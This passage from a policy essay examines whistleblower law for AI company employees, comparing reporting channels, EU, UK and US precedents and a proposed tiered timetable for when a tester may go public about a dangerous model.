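If officials had a duty to reply to disclosures, neglect would be easier to detect. The federal bill contains no such duty, and SB 53 places its monthly duty to reply on companies instead of officials. American transport law provides a modest precedent by requiring the government to promptly acknowledge signed reports of security problems in trucking, consider them and take appropriate steps. An AI law could add deadlines, such as seven days to acknowledge a report and 30 to say whether the office has asked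 the company to preserve its records. The reply needn't reveal what the office found, but it would tell the employee whether the channel was working, which she needs to know before taking the much riskier step of going public.

### Could someone hack the office?

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They exploited a flaw in the part of the system that companies used for test filings, some of which contained real financial results. In a 2019 civil complaint, the commission alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million by using stolen files to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016. The commission repaired the flaw in 2016 but did not tell the public about the intrusion until September 2017. Its chairman said then that the commission had learned only in August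 2017 that somebody might have traded on the information.

The commission handles whistleblowers' tips separately from EDGAR, its filing system, so the case doesn't show that hackers can easily reach a tip office. Thousands of companies need to connect to EDGAR, while an office for AI warnings could store its most sensitive files on computers with no internet connection. But hackers obtained unpublished earnings results even though the commission had strong reasons to protect them.

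A theft from an office that receives AI disclosures could do more lasting harm than a theft of unannounced earnings figures. Those figures are worth little once the company announces them, usually within hours or days, but a working jailbreak may be useful for months and a training method for years. An office holding reports from every large developer would also be a more attractive target than a place holding only one.

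Companies lose secrets too, as OpenAI did in 2023, but keeping a second copy at the office adds to the risk. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing a file in a given year, the office has a 5% chance, and the two risks are independent. If both hold the file, the chance that at least one loses it is 14.5%. If the office instead holds a note of where the file is, a thief who breaks into the office gets only the note.

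The test filings suggest the same remedy, because the hackers could take real results only where companies had included them. An AI office could first ask for a description of the danger and the location of the evidence. It could then inspect a jailbreak on the company's premises, or keep a working copy only until it finished testing. If the company might destroy the evidence, the office would instead need to take a copy early and protect it well.

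Officials can also leak deliberately. Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch staff to disclose trade secrets without authority, and freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public. But the Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate, so a member who received the tester's transcripts could read them aloud in the chamber without being prosecuted or sued. The federal bill could reduce this danger by sending hazardous technical material only to designated committees with secure rooms, while still letting employees give any member a plain warning.

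### What changes when the tests are classified?

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that the order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for testing such models. Some of the best evidence about a dangerous model may therefore be classified.

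A company employee who discloses a trade secret to the wrong person usually faces a lawsuit, but she can go to prison if she discloses classified information. The federal bill would not help her, because it protects only a "lawful act" and doesn't say how to report classified material. Even an agency on the bill's list of recipients may have no staff cleared to receive her information.

The tester's own work would usually remain outside these rules. American classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own test results don't become classified merely because the NSA later tests the same model. She could still report her memo, but she could not say that the NSA had reached the same conclusion, even though that might be her most persuasive evidence.

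Some company employees may already have a protected route for unclassified warnings. A federal statute protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. Gitau and colleagues cite it as a precedent. Many AI companies sell to the government, and in May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to put AI on its classified networks. But a court might require the danger to have some connection to the contract, and the statute excludes work for the intelligence agencies. A company that only submits a model for voluntary testing may not be a contractor.

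The officials who run the tests have a separate route. Under a 1998 act, intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and pass it to the head of the agency, who has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee or contractor may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow the head's instructions on secure contact.

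This procedure has most of what the AI bills lack: cleared recipients, deadlines, and a second body outside the agency. It can still fail. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, after government lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed, and Congress received it in late September, after the dispute had become public.

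A similar argument could block a complaint about an AI test. The law covers serious problems in intelligence activities, even when nobody has broken a law, but it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Suppose an NSA analyst finds that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks, and officials let the company release it anyway. She may consider this a serious problem, while her superiors call the release a policy decision.

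The official who receives a complaint before Congress does may also have a stake in how it is handled. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also leads the White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. A complaint to the intelligence agencies' inspector general about how the task force had handled a dangerous model would go to Clayton before it reached Congress. A legislature could avoid this conflict by letting the inspector general send such complaints directly to its committees.

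## When should an employee be protected for going public?

An official who receives a warning may ignore it, have no power to act on it or have a reason to suppress it. Under a regulator-first law, an employee whose warning fails in this way has no protected way to tell the public. A public fallback would protect her if she then spoke to a newspaper or posted her concern online. Most people who want a fallback agree that she should usually try other channels first, but they disagree about how long she should wait and what she may reveal afterwards.

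### The Right to Warn letter and Saunders's examples

Under the fourth principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, employees should be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Once it exists, they should use it first. If it fails, the company should not punish them for publishing confidential information about a risk, though they should avoid releasing more of it than necessary.

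This gives companies a reason to set up good channels. But the letter doesn't define "adequate" or specify who decides, and a company that has just opened a hotline will naturally consider it adequate.

Saunders gives examples of justified and unjustified disclosures in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He is the former OpenAI employee who signed the letter and later told senators about the company's weak access controls. In his example of a justified disclosure, a company promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. An employee called Eve reports a concern, hears nothing for 30 days, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. In his example of an unjustified one, Eve ignores the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property. He also condemns an employee who fills in a whistleblowing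 form with company secrets unrelated to any concern, hoping that somebody will leak them.

Saunders judges companies by similar examples. A hotline fails his test if reports go only to one board member who can identify the caller and may want to keep an embarrassing report quiet. He prefers a system that sends the report at the same time to every director, an official at a relevant regulator and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power, so that no single recipient can suppress it.

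He distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from other confidential information, such as an internal discussion in which managers say they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions. He thinks employees should be able to discuss the managers' remarks in public, because the remarks reveal nothing about how the technology works, but should disclose trade secrets only as a last resort.

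That distinction protects companies from their rivals, but it doesn't deal with information hazards. A working jailbreak would not help a competitor build the model, so under Saunders's definitions it is probably ordinary confidential information, which he would let employees discuss more freely than a training method. He surely didn't intend that. A law based on his distinction would need a separate category for details that help people cause harm, whatever their commercial value.

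His example also leaves out a harder case, in which the company replies on day 29 that it has considered Eve's concern and disagrees.

### Article 15 of the EU directive

Article 15 of the EU's whistleblower directive protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, whether or not they told their employer first, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. According to a European Parliament summary, the time limit is three months, starting seven days after the report, and an authority can extend it to six months in justified cases. Someone who reported on 1 March would wait until 8 June, or until 8 September if the authority extended the limit.

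A worker may go public without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. She may also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

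The exception for irreversible damage suits AI well, since a three-month wait would be useless if a company were about to publish a dangerous model's weights. But employees could also use the exception to avoid the wait in most cases, by arguing that almost any release of a powerful model risks irreversible damage. The requirement of reasonable grounds limits this, but a court would apply it only after the employee had gone public.

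The order in which workers should use the reporting channels was contentious. On 6 March 2019, five days before the final talks, EU governments gave their negotiators more flexibility on this point (Council of the EU, 2019). The version they adopted lets workers go straight to an authority without warning their employer.

Article 15 covers disclosures to a broad range of recipients, but on a narrower range of subjects. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers only breaches of EU law in the areas it lists, so the tester would have to argue that her company had breached the AI Act.

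Britain has had a law that is broad in both respects since 1998. The Public Interest Disclosure Act covers information that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who goes public can be protected if she has already told her employer or a regulator, or reasonably expects retaliation for telling them. She must not act for personal gain, and a tribunal must find that going public was reasonable, considering who received the information and how serious the problem was. The test is looser for exceptionally serious dangers. An employee at Google DeepMind's London headquarters may therefore already have a fallback that her colleagues in California lack.

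### Is public protection unprecedented in the United States?

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, advises American legislators not to copy these rules. It accepts that international best practice protects people who go public about grave dangers or persistent neglect, but calls such protection "unprecedented in the US" and recommends stronger official channels instead. Its model law would protect workers who disclose a broad range of information to a narrow set of recipients, and would give them immunity from civil and criminal liability for those disclosures.

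The law can protect a federal employee who goes to a reporter without first trying another channel. The provision that Robert MacLean relied on, which PEER's *Whistleblower Protection Act* reproduces, protects "any disclosure" of a substantial and specific danger, with the exceptions at issue in his case.

The claim is stronger for private companies. Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited computer controls at Boeing. From February 2007 they complained to managers about pressure to approve the controls and about software they believed let unauthorised people change audit ratings. They later spoke to a Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter, and Tides forwarded internal emails and documents. In July the newspaper reported that Boeing had failed for three years to prove it could protect its computer systems from theft and manipulation. Boeing dismissed both men.

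The auditors sued Boeing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of public companies who report fraud. Silverman (2011), in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, wrote for the federal appeals court that covers California that the provision they used did not protect leaks to the media, because Congress had listed three kinds of recipient: federal agencies, members or committees of Congress, and people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The auditors argued that a newspaper story might "cause information to be provided" to officials. Silverman replied that this reasoning would protect a disclosure to anybody, and noted that Congress had written "any disclosure" into the law for federal employees when it wanted that result.

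The AI Whistleblower Protection Act also lists recipients and leaves out the press, so courts in California would almost certainly read it the same way. Whistleblower Network News' *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* (2011) called the ruling a major setback and said that going to the media could never be protected under Sarbanes-Oxley. The second claim slightly overstates the ruling, because the court declined to decide whether a different paragraph of Sarbanes-Oxley might protect press contact.

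Boeing's policies presumed that all the company's nonpublic information was proprietary, confidential or a trade secret. If protection for going public as a fallback excluded whatever an employer calls a trade secret, an employee of such a company could publish almost nothing.

Other rulings have protected workers outside the federal government whose concerns reached the press. Joe Gutierrez assessed safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the government. In 1996 he told a public interest group and two members of Congress that the laboratory was breaking environmental rules. Local newspapers reported his concerns, and journalists interviewed him. His supervisor wrote that managers did not want to read about such deficiencies in the media, and Gutierrez received a smaller pay rise than his colleagues. A Labor Department review board ruled that the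 laboratory had retaliated against him, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Whistleblower cannot be punished for revelations in news media* (2002).

The nuclear whistleblower law behind Gutierrez's claim also covers private companies, though he did not work for one. It requires less of a worker than many other statutes do. In a 2002 case about nuclear weapons workers, summarised in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the same board held that a worker needs only a reasonable belief that compliance with safety standards is in question. She need not cite a rule or prove a violation. But the concern must be specific. In a later case against the power company NextEra, the board refused to protect routine staffing discussions that did not clearly involve nuclear safety.

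In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a case involving an ordinary private employer, a federal court in Kansas held that the workplace safety statute can protect an employee who takes a safety complaint to a newspaper. That statute covers dangers to workers, so it would not help someone warning about a danger to the public.

American law therefore has precedents for protecting employees who talk to the press, but it seems to lack a general statute that tells private employees in advance when they may go public. Ganz and Koch's advice may still be good tactics. Bullock and Arnold found little vocal opposition to the federal bill in mid-2025 and thought its limits on who may receive disclosures were sensible. Extending the bill to cover disclosures to the press would give AI companies a stronger reason to oppose it.

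### How the European Court of Human Rights weighs a disclosure

Article 15 sets conditions in advance, whereas the European Court of Human Rights weighs each disclosure afterwards, under the right to freedom of expression. Its leading case, *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), concerned the disclosure of lawful practices.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. He gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, which appeared in a television programme about tax avoidance. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to five that his conviction violated his freedom of expression.

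The court considers six things: whether the employee had another effective channel, whether the information was authentic, whether they acted in good faith, how much the public stood to gain from the information, what harm the disclosure did, and how severe the punishment was. It usually expects employees to try internal channels first. But the tax arrangements were part of PwC's normal, lawful business, so Halet had no wrongdoing to report to his managers. The court accepted that in such a case an employee may go directly outside the company, including to the media if necessary.

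The public's interest carries the most weight when a disclosure reveals illegal conduct, less when the conduct is lawful but reprehensible, and the least when the information only contributes to a public controversy. The tester's report would probably fall into the middle category.

The European judges also said that courts must now count all of a disclosure's harmful effects, including those on people other than the employer. Luxembourg's appeal court had considered only the damage to PwC, and had not explained why it outweighed the public's interest. Halet's disclosures also harmed PwC's clients, professional secrecy and the public interest in preventing theft. The judges decided that the public's interest in the tax debate outweighed all of this harm together.

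Because the test counts harm to everyone, if the tester published a jailbreak that helped someone make a weapon, that danger would count against her even if her employer lost nothing. If she published only the claim and the record of the company's decision, the company's embarrassment would count, but a court could weigh it against the public's strong interest in knowing. The test could therefore protect her for publishing one part of her memo but not another.

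The court's six-part test is much less useful to an employee before she publishes. Four of the dissenting judges complained that the category of information "sparking" a debate was so vague that almost anything could fall into it. Halet won about ten years after he handed over the documents, and an earlier panel of the same court had ruled against him. An employee deciding whether to call a reporter can't predict the result of a test that divides judges. A legislature can do much of the weighing in advance by listing what an employee may publish and when.

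### Asking questions and storing disclosures

An employee may be able to avoid going public if she can first find out whether her concern is sound. Koch's organisation runs a service for this called Third Opinion. An insider asks questions anonymously over a secure platform, without revealing confidential information, and helps choose the independent experts who answer them.

The tester could ask a virologist whether a certain kind of help would matter to someone who already had a biology degree. The answer might show that she had overestimated the danger, which would prevent a false alarm. It might also help her write a more precise report. But the experts can judge only what she tells them. Without the transcripts, they can't tell her whether the model's answers were correct, and a very specific question might reveal which company or test she means.

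Psst.org, a nonprofit started in 2024, addresses a different problem: employees are reluctant to speak alone. It lets people store information in an encrypted digital safe, and its lawyers can check the safe for similar concerns from others. A tester could deposit an account of the release decision and wait to see whether colleagues did the same.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this might help. Suppose five testers know about the danger, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it alone. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 23%. If each instead has a 40% chance of making a deposit, because it seems safer, the chance that at least two do is about 66%. Two matching accounts are also more convincing than one, so the testers may need to reveal fewer documents to be believed.

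Stored disclosures would attract thieves, as a government office's files would, so a tester should deposit a description of her evidence rather than the jailbreak itself. The federal immunity for disclosures to lawyers might not cover her if she includes trade secrets about a lawful release. Waiting for a matching disclosure is also dangerous if the release is soon.

### The tester's memo in a tiered design

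A tiered law could set out in advance what the tester may send to each recipient. The timetable below is one possibility, which uses Saunders's 30 days and the directive's seven-day acknowledgement. It assumes that the regulator can order a company to preserve and produce evidence.

| Day | What happens | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tester reports to the company and the regulator at the same time | Company: the whole memo. Regulator: the claim, the scores, an outline of the test method, the record of the decision, and the location of the test files and the jailbreak |
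| 7 | The regulator acknowledges the report and orders the company to preserve its records | Tester: confirmation that the order exists |
| 8–29 | The regulator's specialists examine the evidence, on the company's premises if possible | Regulator: the full test and a working jailbreak, held securely |
| 30 | The regulator says whether it is acting | Tester: a reply without technical details |
| 31 | If nobody has taken appropriate action, the tester may go public | Public: the claim, the overall score, who ran the test and how, the fact that a jailbreak exists, and the record of the decision without its technical findings |

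The law would never protect her for publishing the jailbreak, the hazardous test questions and answers, or the scores for individual laboratory tasks. Those details would still help an attacker after day 30.

An employee may not recognise every hazardous detail in her draft, so the office could offer to check it. Its specialists would have five days to mark technical passages that could help someone cause harm, but they couldn't remove criticism. If she accepted their changes, she couldn't lose protection for having revealed too much. If they missed the deadline, she could publish the parts that the law already allows, so officials couldn't stop her indefinitely by never finishing the check.

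The case is harder when the office replies but disagrees with the tester than when it doesn't reply at all. The office might examine the jailbreak and conclude that the danger is small. It may be right, since its specialists may know more virology than the tester does, but it may also be defending its earlier decision to ignore the model. A second body that had no part in that decision could review the reply within 14 days, about as long as inspectors general get to assess urgent concerns about intelligence work. If it found the reply unreasonable, the tester would be protected for going public.

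Urgent cases need a shorter timetable. If the company were about to release the weights, the regulator might have seven days instead of 30. If the release were due the next day, the tester could publish the claim immediately, as long as she reported to the regulator at the same time. The jailbreak would stay restricted even then.

The public tier would be usable only if the law also stopped the company from suing an employee under her NDA. A legislature could limit her immunity to the listed items, so that the company could still sue over source code, training methods or anything else she published.

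Under this timetable Tides and Neumann would probably still have lost, because they went from their managers to a reporter without trying a regulator. But they would have known that a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission would start the timetable, and they might have preferred that to forwarding emails to a journalist.

### A comparison of expected harm

Whether a fallback makes the public safer depends on how people respond to it. The numbers in this comparison are invented and only show which responses matter most.

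Suppose 100 testers at different companies each report an equally dangerous release. An uncorrected danger does 10 units of harm. A redacted public warning does one, because it directs some attackers to the product. Publishing a working jailbreak does 20.

Under a regulator-first law, officials correct 60 of the dangers. With a public fallback, they correct 70 because a deadline is approaching. The other 30 testers publish redacted warnings, and public pressure gets 15 more dangers corrected. But the fallback also makes going public seem more acceptable, and five testers misjudge the rules or lose patience and publish a jailbreak.

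| Source of harm (invented numbers) | Regulator-first | With public fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers nobody corrects, 10 units each | 40 dangers: 400 | 15 dangers: 150 |
| Redacted public warnings, 1 unit each | None: 0 | 30 warnings: 30 |
| Published jailbreaks, 20 units each | None: 0 | 5 jailbreaks: 100 |
| Total | 400 | 280 |

The fallback does less harm here, but more published jailbreaks would reverse the result. With none, the fallback would cause 180 units of harm, 220 fewer than the regulator-first law. With eleven, the two would do equal harm, and with twelve the fallback would do more.

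The result also reverses if officials are better. If they corrected 90 dangers under either law, the regulator-first law would result in 100 units of harm. The fallback would result in 160, made up of 50 from the five dangers that remained after publicity, 10 from the ten warnings and 100 from the five jailbreaks. A public fallback is therefore most valuable where officials are weak, and may do net harm where they are already quick and competent.

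The comparison favors the regulator-first law by assuming that nobody leaks a jailbreak under it. Some employees with no lawful way to reach the public might leak one anonymously, so the relevant number is the harmful leaks the fallback adds minus those it prevents. But the comparison also favors the fallback by leaving out false alarms. An employee who is honestly mistaken could damage a company that has done nothing dangerous, and a correction rarely gets as much attention as the original story.

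### Would a fallback make regulators act or invite early leaks?

Supporters of a fallback expect officials to work faster when an employee can reveal that they did nothing. Project Zero's deadlines for software companies work on the same principle. A French group that supports whistleblowers told the court in Halet's case that a warning usually has no effect without media coverage. The group's members meet whistleblowers after official channels have failed them, so they probably see few cases in which a quiet report worked.

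Ganz and Koch offer a milder remedy. They want legal deadlines for agencies to acknowledge and answer reports, because they think the belief that nothing will happen is the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers. They would not let employees go public when an agency misses a deadline. The deadlines might be enough if a court, a legislative committee or an inspector general enforced them. Otherwise, an agency could miss them with little consequence, and nobody outside it except the employee would know.

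Saunders suggests a step between a private complaint and a public disclosure. The independent body that receives reports could announce that several employees have raised confidential concerns about an issue and that it thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly. This would pressure the company and the regulator without revealing a score or a document. It would work only if people trusted the body, and a company could still reply that the unnamed concerns were baseless.

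Opponents have good reasons to fear that a fallback would also change behaviour before the deadline. An employee who had already decided to talk to the press might file a report with little detail just to start the waiting period. A legislature could respond by starting the period only when the report contains enough detail for an official to investigate. Officials might also order a company to withdraw a safe model because they feared press coverage on day 31. Companies might tell fewer employees about worrying test results, much as Conjecture limits who knows about its secret projects, and fewer people would then be able to warn anyone.

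A fallback could also delay leaks. An employee who knows she can speak lawfully in 30 days, but will lose her protection if she speaks sooner, has a reason to wait that she lacks now. This would probably influence people who want to keep their careers more than people convinced that a catastrophe is close, who might publish early under any law.

The public warnings from AI employees since 2024 can't settle the dispute, because the people who gave them had no such protection. Federal employees do have it, but they are a poor comparison because most don't handle jailbreaks or training methods, and separate criminal laws protect classified information. A legislature could get better evidence by enacting a public tier for a few years and requiring the regulator to publish how many reports it received, how many deadlines it missed, how many employees then went public and how many of those revealed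 hazardous details. The regulator would have an interest in exaggerating the last figure, so an outside reviewer with access to the reports would need to check it.
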